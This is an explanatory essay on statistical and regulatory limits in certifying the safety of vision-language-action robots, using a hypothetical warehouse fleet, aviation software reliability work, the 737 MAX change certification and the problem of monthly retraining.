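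The warehouse company could add hazards to its list from incident reports and near misses. This should work well for frequent, minor problems. Workers would soon report that the robot lets go of a tote when someone helps it, ideally before anyone is hurt. It works badly when the first occurrence kills someone, or when the harm comes long after the robot's action. For example, people may not connect a gas leak on Friday with two totes that the robot stacked on Monday.

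Until those reports come in, the company operates robots with a hazard list it knows is incomplete. It therefore needs evidence of how often the robots cause injuries, including kinds that nobody has listed.

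## Can testing show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

The most direct evidence comes from the company running its robots for a long time and counting every injury, including kinds that nobody had thought of. Whether this is practical depends on how many hours it takes.

### The rule of three

Suppose the robots injure people at an unknown rate of λ per hour, and the company runs them for T hours without an injury. If injuries are independent and the rate is constant, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which the company would have had only a 5% chance of getting through all T hours:

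e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

This is the rule of three. It works for trials as well as hours, so no failures in n trials gives an upper bound of about 3/n. The warehouse fleet works 2 million hours a year, which leads to these times:

| Rate to show | Injury-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | Less than a week |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 1.5 years |
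| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 15 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 1,500 years |

A single injury replaces the 3 in the formula with 4.7, so the company would then need 4.7 million hours to show 10⁻⁶.

The hours count only if they resemble real use. Three million hours in empty aisles would not show whether a robot is safe around workers, and an hour in which someone stepped in to prevent an accident should not count as failure-free. Some companies keep people on call to intervene. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence, which develops VLAs, says the newest model causes "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

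### Why nobody can test down to one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA for a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such a computer fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000 tested at once.

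Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. In the first, developers fix each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and assumed that this trend would continue perfectly. Even then, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

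The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. For a program that receives one input a day, about 1.3 years of testing is enough if each test takes a tenth of a second. But flight computers and robots receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing this way saves little time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For someone with no earlier evidence about the software, the probability of another t hours without a failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

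t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1.5 years without an injury, the warehouse company would have only a 50% chance of going another 1.5 years without one. It would need a billion injury-free hours before it had the same chance of a billion more.

Other evidence could justify more confidence, but it has to be very strong. Someone who tests software for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million must have more or less believed that before the test. A good development process adds only limited support. Even if a developer's ten earlier products all met the target, the estimated chance that the next one will is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so the failure-free hours before a repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program.

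It is hard to know beforehand that a particular program is reliable enough, though neither paper claims that extremely reliable software cannot exist. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the electronic safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These arguments are more than 30 years old and were made about ordinary programs, but they also apply to a VLA because they depend only on a program's inputs and outputs. A VLA is in a worse position because its developers lack much of the other evidence available for aviation software.

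### How well the robots do now

Robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five sets of robot tasks. In August 2026, the leading policy succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on a quarter of the tasks. By November, a new leader did so on 43%. But the best language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in a test with real robots.

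*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model on 10 November. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports the model's results by task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) covers a test by the robot maker Figure, which counted a trial as successful only if the robot finished the whole task. *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a robot running programs that a language model had written beforehand.

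| System | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, with a planning model | Sorting metal brackets on a Mercedes-Benz production line | 96% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Closing the lid of a toolbox | 93% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Moving a hanging cup to a table | 75% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 52% |
| Programs written with Claude Opus 5.5 | Eight tasks for two arms, 30 trials each | 92% |
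| Figure's Helix 2.5 | Tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. If a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. For 9 successes in 10 trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates an interval of 60% to 98%. *Physical AI* estimates that researchers need about 356 trials of each policy to distinguish one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70%.

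DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials behind the 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval would be 86% to 99.5%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the interval would be about 95% to 97%.

Generalist AI states that its model GEN-1 succeeds more than 99% of the time on several simple tasks. Its partner Elite Robots (2026) reports more than 1,800 block stackings and more than 200 box foldings without human intervention. By the rule of three, 1,800 such stackings put the failure rate below about 1 in 600 with 95% confidence. But 200 such foldings are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%, so they cannot establish a 99% success rate on their own. Generalist AI also says some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful, according to The Robot Report.

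All these intervals assume independent trials, but robot trials often aren't independent. *LEAF* (2026), which tests language models that control robots, reports fresh runs that failed in exactly the same cases as earlier ones. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the same outcome in 54 of 60 pairs of runs, and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 did so in 52 of 72. Repeating a trial with the same tote in the same place therefore adds little information. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that support for a claim that a robot can handle objects it has never seen depends on how many objects the researchers tried, regardless of how many times they tried each one.

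### A failed task and a dangerous one

Suppose each warehouse robot moves 30 totes an hour and succeeds 96% of the time. Each robot then fails 1.2 times an hour, and the fleet fails 2.4 million times a year. Nearly all these failures are harmless, such as a missed grip. But if one in 10,000 seriously injured someone, the fleet would cause 240 serious injuries a year. For the rate of serious injuries to fall to 10⁻⁶ per robot-hour, or two a year across the fleet, only one failure in 1.2 million could cause one.

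Raising the success rate would help, but a robot can complete its task and still be dangerous. It may deliver a tote to the right place after swinging it past a worker's head. The tote left over the edge of a high shelf would also count as a success, even though it could fall. The company therefore has to count dangerous actions separately from failed tasks.

Developers have begun testing models for specific safety behaviors. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes separate tests of whether a model notices people nearby, brings the robot to a safe stop and refuses unsafe commands. Another DeepMind test uses hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model rather than the new vision-language-action (VLA) model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model.

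That is a large improvement, but the figure is per request, while a safety target is per hour. If someone made such a request once every 1,000 robot-hours, the fleet would receive 2,000 a year, and about ten would get through. The company would need to know how often people make these requests, which no benchmark measures.

### From a safety target to a model's error rate

Aviation guidance does not explain how to derive an acceptable error rate for a neural network from an accident limit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proposes a method. Pai works at NASA's Ames Research Center and has contributed to the joint committee's work on the draft standard for machine learning.

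In Pai's example, a network watches for "no entry" signs while an aeroplane taxis, and warns the pilots if they are about to enter a closed area. A missed warning is a minor failure, since the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves. A fault tree sets the system's limit at 2 × 10⁻⁴, or two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

The system takes 12 images as it approaches the sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, then

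P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways in which i of the 12 images can be misses. At p = 0.1 the result is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, and it reaches the limit at about p = 0.124. A network that misses the sign in every tenth image is therefore good enough. Pai sets 0.1 as the requirement and calculates how many test images would show, with 99.9% confidence, that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 of the true one:

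ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

This result is attractive because it turns a demanding safety limit into a modest requirement that a company can test. But consecutive images of the same sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If dirt hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next.

Suppose the network misses one sign in ten in every one of its 12 images and detects all the other signs in every image. Its miss rate per image is exactly 0.1, so it meets the requirement, but the system misses 10% of the signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai answers that the formula should only set the requirement and that the tests have to use realistic image sequences. The company then has to test whole approaches to a sign. By the rule of three, it needs 15,000 approaches without a failure, which is feasible for a limit this mild.

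The warehouse company could use the same method for detecting people, but it would need to be just as careful, because a network that fails to recognise a crouching worker in one image will probably fail in the next eleven too.

### Multiplying two modest numbers

A safety layer offers another way to reach a low rate without billions of test hours. Suppose the VLA does something dangerous once in 100 hours, and an independent monitor misses one dangerous action in 10,000:

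10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

The company can measure both numbers. A few thousand hours in a closed aisle would give a good estimate of how often the VLA acts dangerously. For the monitor, engineers could stage 30,000 dangerous actions with dummies. If it caught them all, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one in 10,000 on its miss rate, as required. This testing would be far quicker than 3 million hours of operation.

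Now suppose that in 1% of the dangerous cases, whatever misled the VLA also blinds the monitor, such as a pallet in front of a camera they share. The monitor catches nothing in those cases, so the rate becomes

10⁻² × (0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁴ per hour

The fleet would have about 200 unprotected dangerous actions a year instead of two. Improving the monitor's software would barely help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared 1%.

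The staged tests would not reveal this unless someone thought to include the pallet. To measure the overlap, the company has to wait for the VLA to make its own mistakes, then check whether the monitor catches them. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than one in 10,000 takes 30,000 such mistakes. At one mistake per 100 hours, that is 3 million hours, as long as testing the complete robot.

Butler and Finelli proved a general version of this for programs that vote. Suppose three programs control an aircraft, each is wrong with probability 10⁻⁶ per decision, and the system fails when at least two are wrong together. At one decision a second, the chance of failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10⁻² if they are not. Showing by testing that joint errors are rare enough would take at least as many hours as testing the whole system.

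It is also unsafe to assume that errors are independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A half-hidden worker in bad light is a hard input for both a VLA and a camera-based monitor, even if different companies trained them.

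The best argument for independence is therefore physical. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so dim lamps and unfamiliar vests affect it much less than they affect a camera. A pallet still blocks both if they are mounted side by side, so the company can put a scanner on the other side of the aisle.

Even then, the argument may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming extremely improbable accidents "are so often wrong", and does not attribute this to dishonesty. Suppose a careful analysis gives a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake and the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The expected rate is then about 10⁻⁷, and calculating a rate below 10⁻⁹ would barely change it if the chance of a mistake stayed at 1%.

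### Making rare events happen in a simulator

Rare-event simulation saves time by making dangerous situations common and correcting for that afterwards. Say a worker steps out from behind a rack on one pass in 10,000, and the robot hits the worker in one of every 1,000 such cases. The probability of a collision is 10⁻⁷ per pass, so an ordinary simulation would need about 10 million passes to produce one. If a simulated worker steps out every time, about 1,000 passes are enough, and engineers divide the result by 10,000. More generally, they multiply each simulated accident by

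(probability of the situation in reality) / (probability of the situation in the simulator)

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how often workers actually step out from behind racks, and someone has to find that out. If the true figure is one pass in 1,000, the calculated risk is ten times too low. The simulator also has to reproduce what happens after a worker steps out. It never produces a situation that nobody has programmed, however many passes it runs.

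The physics of a wheeled base braking on a dry floor is fairly simple, and engineers can check it with measurements. Even so, Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot kept to its path in simulation but not on a real floor. Contact is harder to simulate. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes how NVIDIA and its partners are extending simulation from walking robots to delicate work such as aligning gears and connecting cables. This is useful for training, because an imperfect simulator can still produce a good policy, but a safety calculation needs the actual force on a finger caught between a tote and a shelf.

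People are even harder to simulate. Real workers get used to the robots, take shortcuts and put their hands under a tote to help, but a simulated worker does these things only if someone programmed it to.

Some simulators already predict average performance accurately. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a learned model that generates video of what would happen when a robot carries out given actions. The predicted success rates for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions, closely tracked the real ones, with a correlation of 0.983. But if something never happens in 90 sessions, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, so the result does not show that the simulator would accurately predict one-in-a-million injuries.

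Engineers can also combine real and simulated trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) investigates how to get a valid confidence interval from a few real trials and many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that correcting a simulator with paired real trials reduces the number of real trials needed by at most a quarter, and not at all when the real and simulated results are unrelated. If the same limit applied to injuries, the 3 million hours would fall to 2.25 million at best.

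### Certificates calculated from samples

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes applying aviation's numerical limits to neural networks without looking inside them. An authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then uses a program called RoMA to show that the network stays within the limit.

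RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an image and records the network's highest score for any wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates how often a wrong answer would score highest. An extended version averages the results over many images and adds a margin of error.

The method is fast and works on networks of any size. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact calculation. But an error of up to 1% is far too large to confirm a probability of 10⁻⁹. Estimates that small come from extending the normal curve far beyond the samples, and a statistical test on those samples provides little evidence about events that rare.

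The margin of error also makes testing difficult. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which lets a developer calculate the number of samples in advance. They do not give the number for a limit of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, but if the margin of error has to be as small as the limit, the developer would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. Testing them at a million images a second would take about 70,000 years.

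Their example is an automatic emergency brake for cars, but they describe the procedure without reporting measurements. The procedure starts with images that the network already classifies correctly, so it can estimate how often glare would hide a pedestrian whom the network normally detects, but the sample would not include a crouching person whom the network never detects. For language, the normal distribution often does not fit. Random typing errors usually violated the assumption of normality, although the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values in a check.

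The warehouse company could use such a method to compare versions of its person detector or to find which disturbances cause the most trouble, but it could not treat the result as the robot's accident rate.

### Proving the small parts

For a small enough program, engineers can replace testing with mathematical proof. The program that limits the robot's speed near people, for example, may have a few hundred lines. A VLA has billions of parameters, and exact methods for verifying neural networks become too slow at far smaller sizes. The one that Levy and Perl describe repeatedly hit its 24-hour time limit on networks with slightly more than 300 neurons.

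Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. They also recommend keeping the number of interacting parts low so that the reliability calculation stays manageable. The warehouse company would have to separate the gate from the VLA before building either, since it could hardly extract a formally verifiable gate from a finished network.

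A proof covers a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this description may be wrong, and that people and proof-checking programs make mistakes. Proof checkers are much better than they were in 1993, so mistakes in proofs are less likely, but the description may still be wrong.

Proof is still the most useful of these methods, because it reduces what the company has to test. If the gate provably stops the robot whenever a sensor reports a person within a set distance, the company does not have to check that rule by trying millions of commands to the VLA. It can concentrate on whether the sensors detect people and whether the brakes work. Engineers can test both many times a day, including with people who are crouching, carrying boxes or half hidden by a pallet. Preventing harms that the gate does not cover, such as those caused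 by a badly placed tote, still depends on the VLA.

### Which number should robots have to meet?

Bishop observes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing gives an upper bound on dangerous failures, but that in practice this bound is not low enough for avionics. It may not have to be as low for robots, because an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, while an accident with a warehouse robot will usually hurt one.

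One way to choose a limit is to start with the risk to a single worker. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as roughly the most that a worker should have to tolerate, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For someone who spends 2,000 hours a year beside a robot, these correspond to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour. The fleet could demonstrate the first rate in three years without a death, but demonstrating the second would take 3,000 years. The robot should account for only part of the allowed risk, because the worker faces other dangers too.

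The other way is to start with the total risk to everyone. Littlewood and Strigini note that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. There could eventually be far more robots than aircraft. Ten million robots working the same hours as those in the warehouse would accumulate 20 billion hours a year. At 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, they would kill 200 people a year, even though each worker's annual risk would be only 1 in 50,000.

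A limit for robots should therefore take both into account. For the warehouse, 10⁻⁶ serious injuries and 10⁻⁸ deaths per robot-hour would be a defensible starting point, and the authority could tighten both as the number of robots grows. The company could check the injury limit by counting injuries directly. Checking the death limit that way would take the fleet 150 years, so the company would instead have to combine proofs, physically separate sensors, and limits on weight and speed.

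How rare failures must be also depends on what the robot replaces. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of surgery, where people fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If the warehouse robots replaced forklifts that injure more people, a limit strict enough to keep the robots out would do harm. That is a reason to measure the forklifts' accident rate before setting the limit.

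Someone other than the manufacturer should set the maximum acceptable rate of dangerous failures, and should do so before testing begins. Levy and Perl compare this rate to a speed limit, which engineers cannot calculate on their own because it depends on how many accidents a society will accept in exchange for mobility. A company that aimed for 10⁻⁶ per hour and had one serious injury in 3 million hours could claim only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the target had not been fixed in advance, the company could easily decide afterwards that this had been its target.

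## Does a certificate survive a new model, body or task?

The warehouse company's evidence that it has met its injury limit covers one version of the robot. The company will soon want a new version, because customers change their totes, workers report near misses, and the supplier of the VLA releases a better model. Suppose the company retrains the VLA every month on its latest demonstrations. If every retraining cancelled the approval, the company would always be waiting for a new one, but if the approval survived every retraining, it would soon be based on evidence about a version the company no longer uses.

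### How aviation handles a change

Under configuration control, the manufacturer records every drawing, part number and software version, and nobody changes one without a documented review. An inspector can then find out exactly which design a particular aeroplane has.

US regulations divide changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the FAA or its delegates must approve the evidence for them.

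Engineers use change-impact analysis to determine how much of the old evidence still holds. Suppose the ground-spoiler team wants a wheel to count as loaded after five readings in a row instead of three. Trace data links that requirement to a few lines of code and their tests. The engineers also look for indirect effects, which here include the spoilers deploying 40 milliseconds later and slightly lengthening the landing. They update the affected tests, then rerun old tests on the rest of the program to catch unexpected effects (regression testing). The rest of the code has not changed, so most of its evidence still counts.

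A change can also affect which rules apply. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026), a changed part and everything it affects must normally meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. An older rule can apply if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer rule would be impractical or add little safety. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

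Both procedures save work by letting engineers declare some areas unaffected, but the Boeing 737 MAX showed that this can be dangerous when the engineers are wrong.

### MCAS and its hazard assessment

The 737 dates from 1967, and Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a change to the previous generation. After the second MAX crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review the approval. The resulting Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how the MAX was certified under a mixture of rules from 1967, 2012 and the years between. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) covers the exceptions, including one for the modern system that organises cockpit warnings.

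The MAX's larger engines tended to raise its nose when the wing was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by turning the tailplane. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where the tailplane has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the maximum tailplane movement per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

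Boeing had graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds, and it kept that grade after the enlargement. Because the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, the grade allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these tests had moved the tailplane without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. In both crashes, the false reading also set off several alarms at once. The safety issues that the FAA (2021) lists to be fixed include the reliance on a single sensor and MCAS's ability to reset itself and push the nose down repeatedly.

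The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule. The rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, connections between systems, or the crew. It let Boeing focus on the changed areas and the areas they affected, without analysing every interaction across the aircraft.

Boeing's own staff did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, under an Organization Designation Authorization that let a unit of the company approve designs. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019), the JATR review found that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of these employees. It also found that the FAA was not involved enough, and did not know enough about what MCAS did, to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. AVweb's *Review Panel* adds that nobody evaluated MCAS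 as one complete function during certification. The JATR team did not reject delegation, but asked whether a less bureaucratic process would help people share important information.

### Reform after the crashes

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The FAA had an independent team evaluate the new MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Another aviation authority started with MCAS but soon widened its review to the entire flight control system, according to the *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*. In 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened oversight of delegation and required the FAA to review the changed-product rule.

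The JATR members wanted manufacturers to evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and mechanics. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support newer safety rules. The FAA set up a committee on this in April 2024. The committee submitted 14 recommendations, and in March 2026, seven years after the second crash, the FAA extended the committee's work so it could finish further tasks.

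In June 2026, the FAA proposed modernising other certification rules so that new and changed aeroplanes take less time and money to certify. It expects safety to stay the same or improve.

MCAS was a conventional program with one main input and one output, so engineers could have traced what it did and repeated the hazard assessment in full. They cannot do this with a VLA, which is the most worrying part of this story for robots.

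### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which developers train and freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing during use.

For learned AI, the developer can collect data in service, retrain the model and release an update, but has to assure the safety of each new version. The FAA notes that this limits how often developers can release updates, and wants methods that match the amount of safety work to the size of the revision. If the surroundings change but the model does not, the usual monitoring of aircraft in service applies.

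Nobody can approve each version of an AI that keeps learning, because a new one could appear at any moment, so the assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests learning AI may need new regulations, such as requirements for continuous monitoring or recurrent certification.

The warehouse company's VLA is formally learned AI, since its weights stay fixed for a month at a time. But the company retrains it on data from the fleet and puts it back into the same fleet, so over a year the robots change much as learning AI would. A robot can also change without retraining if it keeps notes on what workers have told it, such as where Ana likes her totes. The roadmap's two categories do not fit that case well, because the weights are frozen, yet the same instruction may produce a different movement on Friday than it did on Monday.

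### One checkpoint, several bodies

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, illustrates how quickly a robot's model, body and task can now change. Its three models are a vision-language-action model (VLA), a planner called ER 2, and On-Device 2, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer.

The large VLA controls Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo, a two-armed robot with grippers. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that DeepMind used the same checkpoint (one saved set of weights) for the Franka and for Apollo with two kinds of hand. Parada writes that On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

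A model can adapt to a new robot and still not work well on it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the smaller VLA, gives results for two kinds of robot that developers introduced only in the last stage of training. With more hours of data per task, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the other. The previous version reached 6.7% and 33.3%.

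The safety evidence for a model does not carry over when its weights are moved to a new body. Reichwein (2026) argues in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* that a new hand changes the forces, the places where fingers can get trapped, and the timing of an emergency stop, so someone has to repeat the safety work for each body. Reichwein's company has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is right for the hardware. Suppose the warehouse company moves its VLA and safety gate to a heavier base that brakes at 1.2 m/s² instead of 1.6 m/s². At a speed of 1.2 m/s, the distance the robot needs to stop with a 20-centimetre margin grows from 0.95 to 1.10 metres. A gate still set to 0.95 metres would leave only 5 centimetres between the robot and the worker.

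### What DeepMind leaves to the developer

DeepMind's model card for On-Device 2 recommends that customers add separate controllers for collisions, balance and force, along with safety functions specific to their hardware. DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on standing two-armed robots, and the card does not cover the risks of mobile platforms. The warehouse robot has wheels, so its maker would have to examine those risks separately.

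The terms for the planner are stricter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, that covers a robot carrying 12-kilogram totes among workers. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about the earlier version 1.5, says its models are designed to stop when a person enters their area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

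The company may not control when the model changes. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, lists the previous planner, ER 1.6, as shut down, with a deprecation date of 31 August 2026, about a month after ER 2 came out. Developers upgrade by replacing the model's name in their code. An aircraft maker would regard this as a loss of configuration control, because the supplier can withdraw an approved part from every robot at once. A company that needs a fixed version has to run the weights on its own computers or get a contract that guarantees access for years.

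*Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), which copies its scores from DeepMind's charts, reports that ER 1.6 followed safety instructions in 47.2% of tests and ER 2 in 97.9%. The new version therefore scored about twice as high on a property that a safety case might rely on. The next version could score lower, and the company would find out only by testing. New versions can follow quickly. According to Utomo, ER 1.6 came out in April 2026, less than four months before ER 2.

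### Why nobody can call part of a retrained model untouched

Suppose a simplified version of the warehouse robot chooses its speed, in metres per second, with this formula:

speed = 1.2 − 0.5b − 0.5h

Here b is 1 if something bright is in view, h is 1 if something shaped like a person is in view, and each is 0 otherwise. The two values of 0.5 came from training, in which nearly all the workers wore bright vests.

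Then the company buys shiny yellow totes. The robot slows down beside them for no reason, so operators record demonstrations of driving past them at full speed, with nobody around. Training on these new recordings alone lowers the weight on b from 0.5 to 0:

| Situation | Speed before | Speed after |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow tote, nobody near | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Worker in a bright vest | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Worker in dark clothes | 0.7 | 0.7 |

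The new recordings contained no people, yet the robot now approaches a worker in a vest more than three times as fast. If the developers had mixed in the old demonstrations, training could have moved the weight from brightness to human shape instead. The robot would then have slowed to 0.2 for both workers, which is better than before. The description "new recordings of yellow totes" would fit both cases.

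A real VLA has billions of weights, but the same thing happens. For a small training step on a new example z, the output f in some other situation x changes by approximately

−ε ∇f(x) · ∇L(z)

where L is the training error, ε is the size of the step, and each ∇ is a list of how strongly every weight affects the quantity after it. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero only if the effects cancel out or the two situations depend on different weights. A VLA uses largely the same weights for everything, so engineers have no reason to expect zero. To declare "slowing down for people" untouched, they would have to show that the change is negligible for every possible image of a person.

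Change-impact analysis requires engineers to separate the parts of a system that a change affects from the parts it doesn't, and they can't do this for a foundation model. The FAA makes a related point that engineers analysing failures may be unable even to identify a learned system's abnormal behaviour.

Developers can restore some boundaries by design. They could freeze the VLA and train a small add-on network for yellow totes. Ordinary software would switch the add-on on only when a worker selects that task from a screen, and would run the old weights as before for all other tasks. But the add-on could still make the robot do anything during its own task, and the other tasks would not benefit from the new data. Freezing most of the weights without such a switch helps less, because the few that change are still used for every movement.

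### Approve every version again

The strictest way to handle the monthly update is to repeat the whole approval, which would give the new version the same support as the old one, but a month is too short. Showing an injury rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour takes 3 million injury-free hours, and the fleet works about 167,000 hours a month. Each version would be replaced after about one-eighteenth of the hours it needs. A month without injuries shows only that the rate is probably below 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would allow 36 serious injuries a year across the fleet.

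The company can't simply add up hours from successive versions, since that assumes they are equally safe, which is what it needs to prove. It could update every 18 months instead, but the robots would keep making known mistakes between updates, so a rule that delays fixes to dangerous behavior creates a safety risk too.

### Compare it with the approved version

Regression testing is faster because it only checks whether the new version is worse. The company should state the test's statistical power, the probability of detecting a decline of a given size.

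Suppose the approved version does something dangerous in 1 out of 1,000 staged encounters with dummies, and the company has measured this rate well. The company runs the new version through 13,000 independent encounters and rejects it if it does something dangerous 20 or more times. An equally safe version would average 13 dangerous actions and fail about 4% of the time. A version twice as dangerous would average 26 and fail about 90% of the time. At two minutes per encounter, the test takes 433 robot-hours, or about a day with 20 robots.

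That is practical, but it works only for fairly common dangers. If the approved version does something dangerous once in a million encounters, the same test needs 13 million encounters, which would occupy the whole fleet for more than two and a half months. The test also cannot detect dangers in situations it leaves out. In the example with the yellow totes, it would catch the mistake only if some of the dummies wore vests.

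The company should compare every version with the one that the authority approved. If it compares each month's version with the previous month's, and each is 10% more dangerous than the last, most will pass, but after a year the robot will be about three times as dangerous. The 737 reviewers described this cumulative effect. The company also has to accept some false alarms. If an equally safe update has a 4% chance of failing each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 40%. Rerunning the test until the update passes would defeat its purpose.

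### Agree on the changes in advance

Under a pre-agreed change plan, the authority approves a range of future changes together with the tests they must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that contain AI. The maker describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale.

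For the warehouse, the plan might allow new demonstrations from the same building, with the same robot, the same pretrained model and totes of up to 12 kilograms. It would keep the 13,000 encounters and the limit of 19 dangerous actions unchanged. A new gripper or a new pretrained model would be outside the plan, so the company would have to go back to the authority.

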